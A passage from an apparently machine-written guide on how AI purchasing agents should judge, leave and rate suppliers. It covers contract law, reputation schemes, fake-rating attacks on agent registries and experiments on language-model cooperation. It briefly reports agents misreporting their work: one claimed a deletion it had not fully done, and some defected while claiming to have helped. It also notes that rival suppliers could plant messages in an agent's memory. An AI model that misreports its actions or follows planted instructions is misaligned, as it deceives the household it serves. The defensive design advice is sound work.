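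Attachment reduced cooperation, and at full strength only about one player in ten cooperated. Looking back increased cooperation, most of all when players always did it and so left only after two unsatisfactory rounds in a row. The benefit was greater when mistakes were more common. A purchasing agent therefore has reason to wait another week if a supplier has usually been good, but not just because it has always used that supplier.

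A supplier that learns of a rule to leave after two bad boxes in a row can cheat every other week without triggering it. The probability estimate avoids this problem because one bad box outweighs three good ones, so a supplier that alternates looks worse every fortnight. The agent should therefore base its decision on the estimate and use the count only as a quick check.

The option to leave remains valuable when agents make mistakes. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Boyd (2025), in *Repeated prisoner's dilemma with errors and option to leave*, studied all 162 strategies that respond only to the previous round, in a population whose members make mistakes. When outside events rarely broke up partnerships, cooperation was greater and more robust with the option to leave than without it. Strategies that never leave, such as tit-for-tat, almost died out.

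Players can also step back without leaving for good. In *Evolutionary dynamics in repeated optional games* (Chen, Zhou and Wang, 2022), players can sit out any round for a modest fixed payoff and rejoin later. With groups of three, there were 59,049 possible strategies, but three small families, less than 1% of the total, occupied the population over 96% of the time. All three keep cooperating after everyone cooperates, respond to a defection with a mixture of sitting out and defecting, and return to cooperation within three rounds of a mistake. Removing these families from the simulation reduced cooperation from 94% to 72%. The household can step back in a similar way by skipping an order, which denies the supplier a week's income but leaves the relationship intact if the trouble turns out to be an accident.

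Wardil and Amaral (2018), in *Cooperation in public goods games*, conclude that players should stay, "but not for too long". Their result depends on groups shrinking under a deadline, so it gives a household no reason to drop a good supplier after a year. In their model, groups of ten pay into a common pool, and players drop out at random, whatever anyone has done. If the pool multiplies each dollar by 8 and divides it equally, a contributor gets back 80 cents of it. Once three players have left, the same dollar returns $1.14, so contributing is profitable. Cooperation does best when players drop out fast enough for the group to shrink before the game reaches its maximum number of rounds. If there is no maximum, the advantage of leaving disappears.

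A purchasing agent should leave quickly when honest replacements are easy to find, the evidence is clear and another violation would do serious harm. It should wait when accidents are common, the evidence is poor or the opening period with a new supplier is long. An agent that buys vegetables every week should probably be patient with most suppliers. One that buys computing time by the hour, with automatic checks and dozens of sellers, can leave after one or two failures.

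### Language models have rarely had the choice

Few published experiments let language-model agents leave a partner partway through a long relationship and look for another. Akata and colleagues kept GPT-4 with one partner for the whole game. Ufeoshi and colleagues asked for a single move after an invented history. Agents in Anthropic's Project Deal could choose whom to trade with, but each sale was separate and the market closed after a week. The evidence on leaving therefore comes from mathematics, simple simulated agents and people.

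Nobody can say with much confidence whether a current model would leave too early, too late or at the right time. A model's description of its own policy is a poor guide, since Sun and Zhang found that a small model could write more forgivingly while acting less forgivingly. The designer should therefore have ordinary code compare p with the threshold, while the language model can gather the evidence and write the messages.

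### What contract law adds

The exit rule determines whether leaving is worthwhile, but the household may have promised to stay. It can stop whenever it likes if it orders one box at a time, but if it has committed to four weeks of boxes, a bad box does not automatically end that commitment.

Under American law, one side may end a contract early if the other commits a *material breach*, a failure serious enough to defeat much of the point of the deal. For anything less, the injured side can claim compensation but has to carry on, and leaving would itself be a breach. To judge whether a breach is material, the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981) has courts consider how much of the expected benefit the injured side lost, whether money can make up for it, how much the other side would forfeit, how likely the other side is to put things right, and whether it acted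 in good faith. An agent deciding whether to leave has to answer similar questions.

Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every American state has adopted for sales of goods, a buyer who receives goods in instalments may cancel the whole contract only if the bad deliveries substantially reduce its value. Second-grade tomatoes in three otherwise good boxes might well not be enough to justify cancelling, though celery in a box for an allergic child probably would be. A buyer who accepts a bad delivery without promptly giving notice of cancellation can also lose the right to cancel over it. An agent that automatically confirms every delivery could give up this right before anyone at home has opened the box.

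Another rule in the Code suits agents particularly well. A buyer with reasonable grounds for doubt can demand written assurance that the seller will perform, and can suspend its own side of the deal in the meantime if that is commercially reasonable. If the seller gives no adequate assurance within a reasonable time, 30 days at most, the buyer may treat the contract as abandoned. The household's agent can send such a demand after the second bad box. Sending it takes little effort, and an honest supplier can easily answer it.

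The two sides can replace most of these general standards with their own terms, and agents need them to do so. A "reasonable time" differs between a weekly box and two programs that deal every hour. The first agreement should define which violations allow immediate exit, within how many boxes the supplier must *cure* (put right) any other problem, and how much notice either side must give.

### Ending the arrangement with the supplier

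In week 7 the household's agent told the supplier that three good boxes would restore the old terms. It should have added that it would recommend ending the arrangement if another box was bad. That warning would have turned an ordinary complaint into notice with a chance to fix the problem, which the supplier failed to do.

The agent now sends the household its recommendation to leave, with an estimate of 0.82 against a threshold of 0.5, photographs of the three boxes, and a switching cost of $22. That cost is what the household would give up by starting again with small boxes from a new supplier. The household should check that the evidence is genuine before it agrees, because a rival supplier that can plant messages in the agent's memory could use them to trigger a recommendation to leave.

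Suppose the household approves, and that it had already committed to one more $20 box in week 10. The agent withdraws the supplier's permission to take advance orders and then sends a signed notice:

| Matter | What the notice contains |
|---|---|
| **Reason** | Second-grade tomatoes in weeks 6, 7 and 8, with the signed log entries and photographs |
| **Last order** | The $20 box agreed for week 10, and nothing after it |
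| **Payment** | In full after inspection, less the agreed credit if the tomatoes are bad |
| **Data** | Delete the address, delivery times, allergy and food preferences after the last delivery, except for records that the law requires. Confirm in writing |
| **Disputes** | To the arbiter named in the first agreement, within 14 days |
| **Return** | Possible after three months, starting again with $10 boxes |

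The order of these steps matters because once the household gives notice, both sides know which round is the last. A supplier that expects no future business has a strong incentive to send poor goods in week 10 and keep whatever it already holds. The household should therefore recover any prepayment and withdraw access before it gives notice, and pay for the last box only after inspecting it. The offer to return helps a little, because the supplier still has possible future business to lose.

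The supplier should delete its record of the allergy last, because it still has a box to pack. The household can't verify the deletion, and one agent that Shapira and colleagues studied reported a deletion it had not fully carried out. The household should therefore change whatever it can, such as a door code or a card number, and assume the supplier will keep the rest permanently. This is another reason to share little in the first weeks.

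The reason an agent gives for leaving should be true, specific and limited to what is in the log. "Three boxes were below the agreed grade" gives an honest supplier something to fix. Accusing the supplier of cheating would be a guess, and at a probability of 0.82 it would be wrong about one time in six.

The household should keep the old log in case the supplier returns. A new packing system or a new owner might be evidence of better conduct, but three months of absence is not.

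### How exits go wrong

An agent's easiest mistake is to leave over an accident, especially if its designer tested it mainly against cheats. At a 5% accident rate, a household that leaves after every bad box breaks with an honest supplier two or three times a year. Each time, it loses 4 points in the opening rounds with a new supplier and has a one-in-ten chance of getting an exploiter.

The opposite mistake is to stay because switching is tedious. Software removes much of the tedium, but a person still has to approve the exit, and people put off such decisions. The household's mandate makes the delay worse because the agent repeats last week's order on last week's terms when nobody answers a question. An ignored recommendation to leave would therefore keep the household with a probable exploiter indefinitely. The mandate should make an exception for this case and have the agent order nothing,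 or at most a $10 box with payment after inspection, until someone answers.

A threat to leave works only if the supplier believes it, and the supplier can do the same arithmetic as the household. If the household would need ten weeks to find someone else, the threat is not credible. A small regular order from a second supplier makes it credible, because the household can then switch without a new opening, and the threshold drops from 0.5 to 0.1. The agent must also not make threats it has no authority to carry out. It may truthfully write that it will recommend ending the arrangement, but not that the household will leave, because the household has not decided.

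The last failure involves many households at once. Suppose 200 of them use copies of the same purchasing agent, and one mislabelled crate spoils all of their boxes. If every copy applies the same rule to the same evidence, an honest supplier can lose 200 customers in an afternoon. The copies would be wrong to treat one accident as 200 separate violations and to assume that replacements were easy to find. If the other suppliers can take on only 20 new households a week, the 200 will go without a box for four and a half weeks on average. Switching then means losing 17.5 points instead of 4, and the threshold rises to 1.85, so none of them should have left.

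The provider can prevent much of this. It can check whether complaints about one supplier trace back to a single crate, and tell each agent how many suppliers have room for new customers. It can also have each agent wait a random number of days before leaving, unless the violation is dangerous. The first households to leave then show how hard it is to find a replacement, and the rest can recalculate before they follow.

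## Use and share reputation

A supplier that loses one customer soon looks for another. The household has ten weeks of evidence about that supplier that the next customer would want, and it wants similar evidence about the next supplier it tries. Reputation can give both customers this evidence, as long as the reports are mostly true and people act on them.

### Helping those who help others

So far the household has rewarded or punished a supplier for how it treated the household. In *indirect reciprocity*, an agent helps those known to have helped others, so an agent benefits from good conduct even towards parties it will never meet again.

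For example, suppose hundreds of households share a courier and sometimes ask each other for an early delivery slot. Giving up a slot costs a household $2, and the slot is worth $5 to the household that gets it. The two will probably never deal with each other again, so the giver can expect a return only from another household.

In 1998 the mathematicians Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund showed when such giving can last. Let c be the cost of helping, b the benefit, and q the chance that a household knows the record of whoever is asking. Suppose everyone helps unless they know that the asker has refused others. A household that always helps gains b − c for each time it gives and receives. One that always refuses pays nothing, and still gets help from anyone who doesn't know its record, which is worth (1 − q)b on average. Helping pays better when

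b − c > (1 − q)b, or q > c / b

With a cost of $2 and a benefit of $5, q must exceed 0.4. If half of the households know the record (q = 0.5), a helper gains $3 and a refuser gains $2.50. If only 30% know it (q = 0.3), the helper still gains $3 but the refuser gains $3.50, so giving dies out. The return also comes later than the cost, so with a discount factor δ the condition becomes δq > c / b. At δ = 0.9, q must exceed 0.44.

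### Refusing a cheat is not cheating

The simplest way to keep a record of reputation is *image scoring*, which raises an agent's score when it helps and lowers the score when it refuses. The flaw is that an agent loses points even for refusing to help a cheat. Suppose a marketplace marks customers down for each cancelled arrangement. A household that leaves a supplier after three bad boxes loses points, and other suppliers start to demand prepayment from it. Households that notice this will stay with bad suppliers to protect their scores.

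Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026), in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, review research that found image scoring unstable, and describe rules that also consider the standing of the other party. Two of them are Simple Standing and Stern Judging:

| What an agent did | Image scoring | Simple Standing | Stern Judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Helped someone in good standing** | Good | Good | Good |
| **Refused someone in good standing** | Bad | Bad | Bad |
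| **Refused someone in bad standing** | Bad | Good | Good |
| **Helped someone in bad standing** | Good | Good | Bad |

Under Stern Judging, a household would lose standing if it let its former supplier return after three months. Simple Standing allows second chances, so it seems the better choice for a vegetable market. Both rules work only if people agree on who is in bad standing. If nobody else knows about the tomatoes, the household's exit looks like an unprovoked refusal, so the household should record the reason along with the exit.

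Software doesn't easily learn these distinctions by trial and error. Lin and colleagues placed a learning agent among others that followed such rules. With each of four standard learning methods, the agent ended up treating everybody alike. With their own method, which calculates how each action will change the agent's reputation and later income, it reached 99% of the payoff from full cooperation.

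### Combining reports

The household will usually find several reports about a supplier and must combine them into one judgement. A plain average is easiest, but anyone who can submit ratings can move it. If a supplier has 20 ratings that average 80 out of 100, another 20 ratings of 100 raise the average to 90. The average also leaves out the size of each purchase and who rated it, so 20 of the supplier's friends who each bought a lettuce count as much as 20 caterers.

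*EigenTrust*, which Sepandar Kamvar, Mario Schlosser and Hector Garcia-Molina published in 2003 for file-sharing networks, gives more weight to raters that others trust. Each agent subtracts its bad dealings with every other agent from its good ones, treats negative results as zero, and divides by the total so that its trust adds up to 1. Suppose the agents of a greengrocer, a baker and a courier trade with each other:

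| Rater | Trust in greengrocer | Trust in baker | Trust in courier |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Greengrocer** | – | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| **Baker** | 0.50 | – | 0.50 |
| **Courier** | 1.00 | 0 | – |

A plain average of the two ratings each receives gives the greengrocer 0.75 and the other two 0.375 each. EigenTrust starts by giving all three raters the same weight, one third. It then multiplies each rating by the rater's weight and adds up what each agent receives. The greengrocer gets (0.50 + 1.00) / 3 = 0.50, and the others get 0.25 each. These totals become the new weights, and the calculation repeats until they stop changing:

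| Step | Greengrocer | Baker | Courier |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| **1** | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| **2** | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.250 |
| **3** | 0.438 | 0.281 | 0.281 |
| **Final** | 0.421 | 0.316 | 0.263 |

The baker finishes ahead of the courier because its praise comes from the greengrocer, which the others trust most.

This loses information too, because the scores always add up to 1 and so rank the agents without showing whether any of them is reliable. A partner that cheated looks the same as one the rater has never met. EigenTrust also treats an honest trader as a good judge of other traders. And if the courier vouches for a newcomer whose fake identities vouch only for each other, weight flows into that group and never out, until the group holds all of it. EigenTrust counters this by returning a fixed share of the weight at every step to a few raters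 trusted from the start.

Free-text gossip keeps the details that both calculations discard. "Good boxes until the orders doubled" is more useful to a new customer than a score of 70. But software can't easily combine such messages, and they can reveal private facts about the person who wrote them. Like a counterparty's messages, they can also carry instructions that the household's agent should not follow.

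### What happened when language models gossiped

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes an early experiment with reputation among language models. The agents could see records of how others had behaved and decided how much to give. But the game had a known last round, so agents that cared only about their own payoff had no reason to give.

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025) presents RepuNet, in which agents gossip and choose partners by reputation. Cooperative agents formed dense clusters and isolated defectors, whereas agents without RepuNet formed only loose connections. About 90% of the gossip was positive. If gossip among purchasing agents is as positive, even a lukewarm report may be a warning.

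Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, object that RepuNet included agents that were altruistic from the start. They told all their agents to maximise their own long-term payoff. In each round a donor could give up some of its payoff to help a recipient, and no pair met twice. The recipient could then send everyone a message about the donor, in one of five tones ranging from praise to harsh criticism. Agents read all the messages and reflected on their strategy before their next choice.

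The researchers tested eight models, five times each, in a game with no fixed end and a discount factor of 0.99. The table gives the share of choices in which donors helped:

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode** | 0% | 100% |
| **GPT-4o Mini** | 36% | 99% |
| **o4-mini** | 0% | 98% |
| **DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode** | 0% | 94% |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | 0% | 94% |
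| **Kimi K2** | 0% | 73% |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 0% | 69% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite** | 8% | 60% |

The last three models varied widely from run to run. In a second game, Gemini's agents cooperated only 23% of the time even with gossip. Agents that didn't cooperate tended to write that cooperating had an immediate cost and that the recipient could never repay them. They overlooked what others would hear.

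Cooperation also failed when the agents knew which round was the last. Reasoning models then mostly refused to help, even when agents could gossip, while some chat models went on helping although it no longer benefited them. Reasoning models also helped less when future payoffs counted for less. Zhu and colleagues conclude that these models respond to incentives and are not simply less cooperative. This helps a designer who can get the incentives right, but it also means that a supplier's agent running on such a model may well cheat on the last box.

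The researchers tested false gossip by adding two attackers that always defected, praised each other and slandered everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the attackers, because they checked the messages against their own experience and helped the attackers less. When donors could describe their own conduct, strong reasoning models were mostly honest, while some weaker ones defected, claimed to have helped, and ended up with less.

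Zhu and colleagues also replaced the messages with a 1 or 0. Cooperation dropped sharply when nobody had told the agents which number was good. Even when the agents knew, several models cooperated less than they did with full messages. Gossip therefore seems valuable partly because agents learn from it what conduct others expect. But the experiment was short, with each agent acting as donor only four times, and all eight models date from 2025 or earlier.

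In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva (2026) varied how far gossip travels. Their agents learned by trial and error and exchanged numerical opinions instead of messages; they were not language models. In groups of five drawn at random from 15 agents, they cooperated in about 95% of rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, however far opinions spread. Without reputation, they always ended up defecting.

That result is weaker than it looks because the researchers added each agent's own reputation, a number between −1 and 1, to its reward in every round. Defection always earned exactly 1 extra point, but a good reputation could be worth up to 2 points more than a bad one, so cooperation could earn more than defection even if no other agent ever reacted to a defector.

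Their second game is more informative about how widely agents should share opinions of each other. Ten agents collected apples, which stopped growing back wherever someone had picked the last one. Agents could also use a beam to remove each other from play for a while. With reputation, agents collected more than 110 apples each, compared with about 50 without it. The harvest was largest, but less equal, when opinions reached everyone. Wu and Silva suggest that an agent with a bad reputation then became a target for the whole population and had little chance to recover. Sharing opinions only with nearby agents kept most of the gains without this effect. All agents reported their opinions truthfully, so the experiment did not test the effects of slander.

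### Why anyone would report a cheat

An honest report about the tomatoes takes effort and mostly helps other households. The supplier may also retaliate with a bad report about the household. A supplier can gain much more from dishonest reports that praise it or run down a rival. A marketplace that relies on goodwill will therefore get too few honest reports and too many bought ones. It could offer a small credit for each report on a verified purchase, whether the report is favorable or not.

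People who punish cheats may also gain a good reputation for it. Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025), in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, used agents running on GPT-4o to reproduce a 2016 study of this effect in people. An agent watched somebody keep all of $10 instead of sharing it, and could pay $2 to take $6 from that person. A newcomer then decided how much to entrust to the agent that had watched. The researchers tripled this amount, and the agent chose how much to return.

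| | Punishers | Non-punishers |
|---|---|---|
| **Share of money the newcomer sent** | 50% | 41% |
| **Share of the tripled money returned** | 55% | 45% |

Newcomers trusted punishers more, and punishers were in fact more trustworthy. The human study found the same pattern. But 65% of the agents punished when the newcomer would hear about it, compared with 49% when nobody would, so some of the punishment was meant to impress the newcomer. An exploiter can gain the same good reputation by denouncing others.

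Cross and colleagues added instructions until the agents behaved like people, and the effect depended on those instructions. Every agent punished when the agents weren't given distinct personalities. Newcomers sent about the same amount to punishers and non-punishers when they weren't prompted to think about what kind of partner they faced. A purchasing agent may therefore ignore a partner's past behavior unless its designer tells it to consider it.

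The same researchers tested gossip in groups of four that contributed to a common fund, and found that it raised contributions. Letting agents vote to exclude a member from the next round raised contributions further when the agents were also instructed to think about their long-term earnings. A household can similarly drop a supplier after a bad report if it has another to choose from, but the village with one greengrocer gains much less from knowing his record.

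### Ratings on a public registry

The largest test of open ratings for software agents so far is ERC-8004, a standard for registries on public blockchains, which are shared databases that no single company controls. One registry gives each agent an identity and another stores ratings. The standard also describes a third for independent checks of an agent's work, but nobody had put it into use on the main networks by May 2026. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on three blockchains from the launch in early 2026 until 13 May. They found about 173,000 registered agents and 155,000 ratings:

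| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Registered agents** | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| **Agents with a valid description and a declared service** | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| **Ratings with no evidence of a dealing** | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| **Typical cost of one rating** | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| **Reviewers flagged as possible fakes** | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| **Rated agents with no ratings left after removal of flagged ones** | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

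Most of the registered identities are placeholders. Even the small shares in the second row may be too high, because a declared service may not work. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) describes the first 10,000 identities, all registered within eight hours. Of these, 7,856 had no link to a description, and only 72 of the remaining links led to a readable file. One address wrote 65.8% of the 980 ratings.

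Ratings on these registries also don't share a scale. The same field holds marks out of 5, marks out of 100, yes-or-no answers and revenue in dollars, and the registry's built-in summary is a plain average of them. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, yet one rating of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero. Even if the registry capped rating values at 100, a single perfect score would lift the typical agent above 90. Submitting a rating costs less than a cent on two of the blockchains.

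The registry bars owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can open a new account and rate from there. This is a *Sybil attack*, in which one actor uses many false identities. To find such attacks, Xiong and colleagues traced the account that first sent money to each reviewer and flagged reviewers who shared a source. A shared source is grounds for suspicion but not proof, since unrelated people can get their first funds from the same place. The researchers also found groups of accounts that gave the same scores and labels to long lists of agents, which is hard to explain as independent opinion. They also found one reviewer who had rated the same agent 1,181 times.

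Little money depends on these ratings so far. On Base, the typical agent whose payments the researchers could trace had received 70 cents in total. The study doesn't establish that anyone lost money because of a false rating. As larger sums arrive, the temptation to post false ratings will grow unless they also cost more to post.

Xiong and colleagues recommend that the registries:

- hide identities that don't lead to a working agent
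- define a unit and range for each kind of rating
- replace the plain average with a median or similar measure, and limit how much one reviewer can count
- require proof of a payment or completed task, or at least show which ratings have it
- make influence more expensive when more money depends on the score
- group accounts that share a source of funds and limit the influence of each group

Using the median keeps a single absurd rating from distorting the score, but it fails when more than half of the ratings are fake. On BNB Smart Chain and Base, flagged reviewers wrote over 90% of the ratings. Requiring proof of payment helps more, but an owner can pay itself from a second account and lose only the transaction fee. The limit on groups is therefore probably the most important of these changes and the hardest to enforce, because a careful cheat will fund each account from a different source.

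### Limiting what fake identities can take

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) limits how much money honest agents can lose to all fakes combined, without trying to detect them. Each agent extends limited credit to others it trusts, and a payment goes through only if a chain of such credit connects the buyer to the seller and every link has enough left.

Suppose two honest households each extend $10 of credit to a dishonest supplier. The supplier creates 10,000 false identities that extend each other $1,000. Any payment from an honest household to a false identity still has to pass through one of the two $10 links, so at most $20 is at risk at any time, however much the false identities praise or pay each other.

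The system sets aside the credit behind each payment until the buyer gives feedback:

| Buyer's feedback | Credit along the chain | Direct credit from buyer to seller |
|---|---|---|
| **Positive** | Available again | Grows by the amount paid |
| **Neutral, or none in time** | Available again | Unchanged |
| **Negative** | Permanently lost | Unchanged |

A new seller gets its first credit by paying a fee of the same amount, so creating a new identity costs money. Malicious buyers can destroy honest agents' credit with unfair complaints only after making real payments to honest sellers. If chains have at most four links, every $10 they pay lets them destroy at most $30 of credit between honest agents.

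Zhang and colleagues report that losses stayed within the limit in simulated attacks with up to 10,000 fakes. They also report that a common payment costs between 4 and 21 cents to approve, which is small next to the price of a $40 box but would be prohibitive for agents that trade for pennies. The guarantee assumes a secure blockchain and a set of honest agents that supply the first credit. If one of those agents is dishonest or careless, the limit can be far too high.

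The limit also rises with good conduct, which helps the patient exploiter. After five good boxes worth $90 in total, the household's direct credit to its supplier would have grown by $90. AgentValve would then allow a $90 order paid in advance, although the household's log contains nothing that large. The household should keep its own rules about order sizes even if it uses such a system.

### When to ask others, and whom to believe

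Reputation is most useful before a first order, when the household has no record of its own with the supplier. It is also useful before an unusually large order, after a change of owner or model, and after a first violation, because other customers may have received mislabelled crates too. For an ordinary weekly box from a familiar supplier, the household should rely on direct trust. Experiments in the next section suggest that repeated dealings support cooperation better than reputation does.

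The agent can combine both kinds of evidence in the Beta model if it limits how much the reports count. Suppose other households report 45 good and 5 bad dealings with a new supplier. The agent scales these down to the equivalent of five dealings, 4.5 good and 0.5 bad, and gets an estimate of

(4.5 + 1) / (5 + 2) = 0.79

This is above the 0.75 the household requires before paying 60% on dispatch, though it should still start with $10 boxes. If the household's own first two boxes are bad, the estimate falls to 5.5 / 9 = 0.61 and the agent insists on paying only after inspection. Without the limit, the estimate would still be 0.85, and the household would keep paying in advance because other people had good luck. The limit also weakens a Sybil attack, since 10,000 perfect ratings can raise a newcomer's estimate only to 0.86.

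Before it counts anything, the agent should check who is behind each report and what it covers:

| Report | How to count it |
|---|---|
| **No proof of a dealing** | Ignore it, unless it warns of danger. Then check the warning |
| **Several reports from accounts with one owner or source of funds** | As a single report |
| **Many households complain about one spoiled crate** | As a single violation |
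| **The writer competes with the supplier or belongs to the same company** | Ignore it, unless the evidence can stand alone |
| **Only small orders** | As evidence about small orders |
| **From before a change of model or owner** | At reduced weight, as evidence about what makes the decisions now |

A report should follow the supplier's company, since the name of its agent may outlast everything behind it.

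### What to publish about the supplier

The household should warn others about its former supplier when the arrangement ends, not in week 6. In week 6 the supplier has sent one bad box and admitted it early. That was probably an accident, and a public complaint would punish the supplier for being honest. By the end of the arrangement the supplier has sent three bad boxes, and other customers would want to know.

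The agent should wait for the last box in week 10 before it publishes its report. Until then the supplier can still affect the report, so it has a reason to pack that box properly. But if a box had contained celery despite the allergy warning, the household should have alerted the marketplace at once, because that violation would have been dangerous. The agent must never offer to suppress a true report in return for a discount, because that would harm the next customer.

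Suppose the last box is good. The household's agent drafts this report, and the household approves it:

| Matter | What the report contains |
|---|---|
| **Dealings** | Nine boxes in about ten weeks, priced between $10 and $40 |
| **Violations** | Three boxes with second-grade tomatoes instead of the agreed first-grade ones |
| **Supplier's conduct** | Admitted the first error before any complaint. Last box good |
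| **Household's response** | Deducted agreed credits, reduced its orders, then left because of the three boxes |
| **Evidence** | Signed entries for all nine boxes, which the arbiter can inspect |
| **Supplier's reply** | In its own words, next to the report |

Like the notice that ended the arrangement, the report includes only what is in the log and doesn't call the supplier an exploiter. It also includes the six good boxes, because reporting only the bad ones would make an honest supplier with many customers look terrible. Other suppliers can see from the line about the household's response that its exit was a justified refusal.

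The supplier should see the draft report and have a week to answer before the marketplace publishes it, since it may have evidence that the household's agent misread the photographs. If both sides review each other, the marketplace should publish the two reviews at the same time so that neither side can retaliate in its review. In ERC-8004, anyone can attach a response to a rating, and a reviewer can withdraw a rating but not delete it. Withdrawals therefore stay visible, which helps expose suppliers that pay customers to retract complaints. When the arbiter finds that a report was wrong, the correction should appear wherever the report does.

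Old reports should count for less over time, as old dealings do in the household's own estimate. A marketplace might halve a report's weight every six months and drop it after two years. Reports of theft or danger should last longer than reports of poor tomatoes. On a public blockchain, reports stay forever, so the software that reads them has to apply the expiry. A supplier whose bad reports have all expired is in much the same position as one with a new name, and should go through the opening phase again.

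Each report also reveals information about the household. Zhu and colleagues warn that gossip systems raise privacy questions and could let agents defame or unfairly exclude people. The published version therefore leaves out the address, the delivery times, the child's allergy and any photograph taken inside the home. It gives a price range instead of exact orders, and appears under the household's pseudonym for that marketplace. The supplier will still recognise its customer from the dates and the mention of tomatoes. If that worries the household, its provider can publish a combined figure for several households, such as 12 bad boxes out of 90, although the supplier then can't answer each complaint separately.

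## Test the agent over long interactions

The household's agent now has rules for opening a relationship, judging a box, answering a violation, leaving, and reading other people's reports. Rules that look sensible individually can still fail in combination over a year of deliveries. The agent's provider can check for such failures before any household relies on the agent by running it against simulated suppliers whose conduct the provider controls. Published experiments on language models help the provider decide what to test.

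### Repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts compared

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares four mechanisms that can make cooperation worthwhile for selfish players. It uses the prisoner's dilemma and three related games. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a price, and the one who names the lower price takes a bonus from the other. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns. In the public goods game, three players decide whether to pay into a common pot.

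The players ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Each had instructions to maximise its own points. The mechanisms worked as follows:

- **Repetition.** The same players met again with a probability of 80% after each round, and saw the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Players got new partners every round and saw what each partner had done in its last three rounds. A detailed version added what the partner's own partners had done before that.
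- **Mediation.** A player could hand its decision to a third party with a published plan, for example to cooperate if everyone delegates and defect otherwise. This mediator chooses the players' actions, unlike one that helps to settle a dispute.
- **Contracts.** Players could agree on payments to each other that depended on what each of them did.

The agents themselves wrote the proposals for mediation and contracts and voted on them. The scores below are average payoffs, where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 means that everyone cooperates fully, rather than the share of cooperative moves.

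| Mechanism | All models equally common | After better-paid models spread |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Repetition** | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| **Reputation** | 0.32 | – |
| **Detailed reputation** | 0.23 | – |
| **Mediation** | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contracts** | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earned more became more common. Tewolde and colleagues could not run the simulation for reputation.

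Tewolde and colleagues prove that each of these mechanisms can support full cooperation among players who care enough about the future. Permanent defection is also an equilibrium under each, so theory does not predict these gaps. The scores depend on which equilibrium the models reach.

The models' written reasons give some idea of why reputation did worse than repetition. Under reputation, the models mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions in 58% of decisions and never appealed to reciprocity. They even cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that free-riding is easier to get away with when partners keep changing, and that a few defectors can make the outcome worse for everyone.

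The detailed version scored slightly lower, even though it lets a reader tell a justified refusal from cheating and so should have helped with the second problem. The difference is no larger than the uncertainty around either score, so the safest reading is that the extra detail did not help. Tewolde and colleagues think the models may handle long histories badly. In a follow-up with the prisoner's dilemma, reputation worked better with shorter histories. It also worked better when future rounds were less likely, contrary to theory.

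### Which mechanism to choose

Contracts had the highest average score, but the gains were very uneven. Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have received under full cooperation, because other players paid it. Claude scored 0.56 with contracts and 0.62 with repetition, though its scores varied so much between games that the difference may be chance. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" when it could sign contracts. A household cares about its own share, which may not rise when a mechanism raises the total.

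Contracts were also easier in the experiment than they are in a vegetable market, because the program had perfect information about every action and enforced every payment. The $4.50 credit for bad tomatoes is a small contract of the same kind, but it works only as well as the household can judge tomatoes. Mediation needs a third party that both sides trust and that can act for them, such as a marketplace that holds the payment until someone has inspected the box.

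Repetition needs no outside enforcer, so it makes sense as the foundation for the household and its supplier. They can add contracts to cover violations that a photograph or a courier can verify. Reputation seems most useful for choosing whom to deal with, and the agent should probably read a short summary of a supplier's reputation instead of its entire history.

The near-perfect scores in the last column depend on users switching to whichever model earns more. Real users may not switch, since participants in Project Deal hardly noticed the difference between models. Relationships in *CoopEval* lasted five rounds on average, because each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. Agents also couldn't leave a bad partner and never defected by accident.

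### Scoring the reasons and the messages

Outcome scores can't distinguish an honest agent from one that is waiting for a chance to cheat. *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) therefore separately scores what an agent does, the reasons it writes down for each decision, and what it tells the other players.

The benchmark has 24 games in four levels. The second level covers repeated dealings, with tasks on lending and default, repeated bargaining and recovering lost trust. It tests whether an agent takes past rounds into account, keeps cooperation going, and handles retaliation, forgiveness and repair. The score for actions can include payoffs and rates of cooperation, retaliation and deception. A judge model rates the agent's written reasoning on motive, planning horizon and understanding of the other side. Separate ratings cover the agent's messages, including whether it did what it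 said it would.

Xie and colleagues tested 11 models and 50 people. Several models that reason at length before answering were good at planning but bad at communicating. In the repeated games, GPT-5 pro scored 89 out of 100 for its actions, 94 for its reasons and 76 for its messages. GPT-5.1 scored 89, 88 and 87 on the same three measures. The best models beat people on outcomes, but people were much more consistent across the three scores.

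Poor communication can harm a long relationship, because a supplier may retaliate against a penalty that nobody explained. An acceptance test should therefore check the agent's messages as well as its orders.

The scores for reasons deserve less weight because Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models tested, assigned them. A written reason may also have little to do with what produced the decision, as with Sun and Zhang's small model. If its own agent gives suspicious reasons, the provider can look at that agent more closely, but it will rarely see the reasons the supplier's agent gives.

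### The same instructions in a different layout

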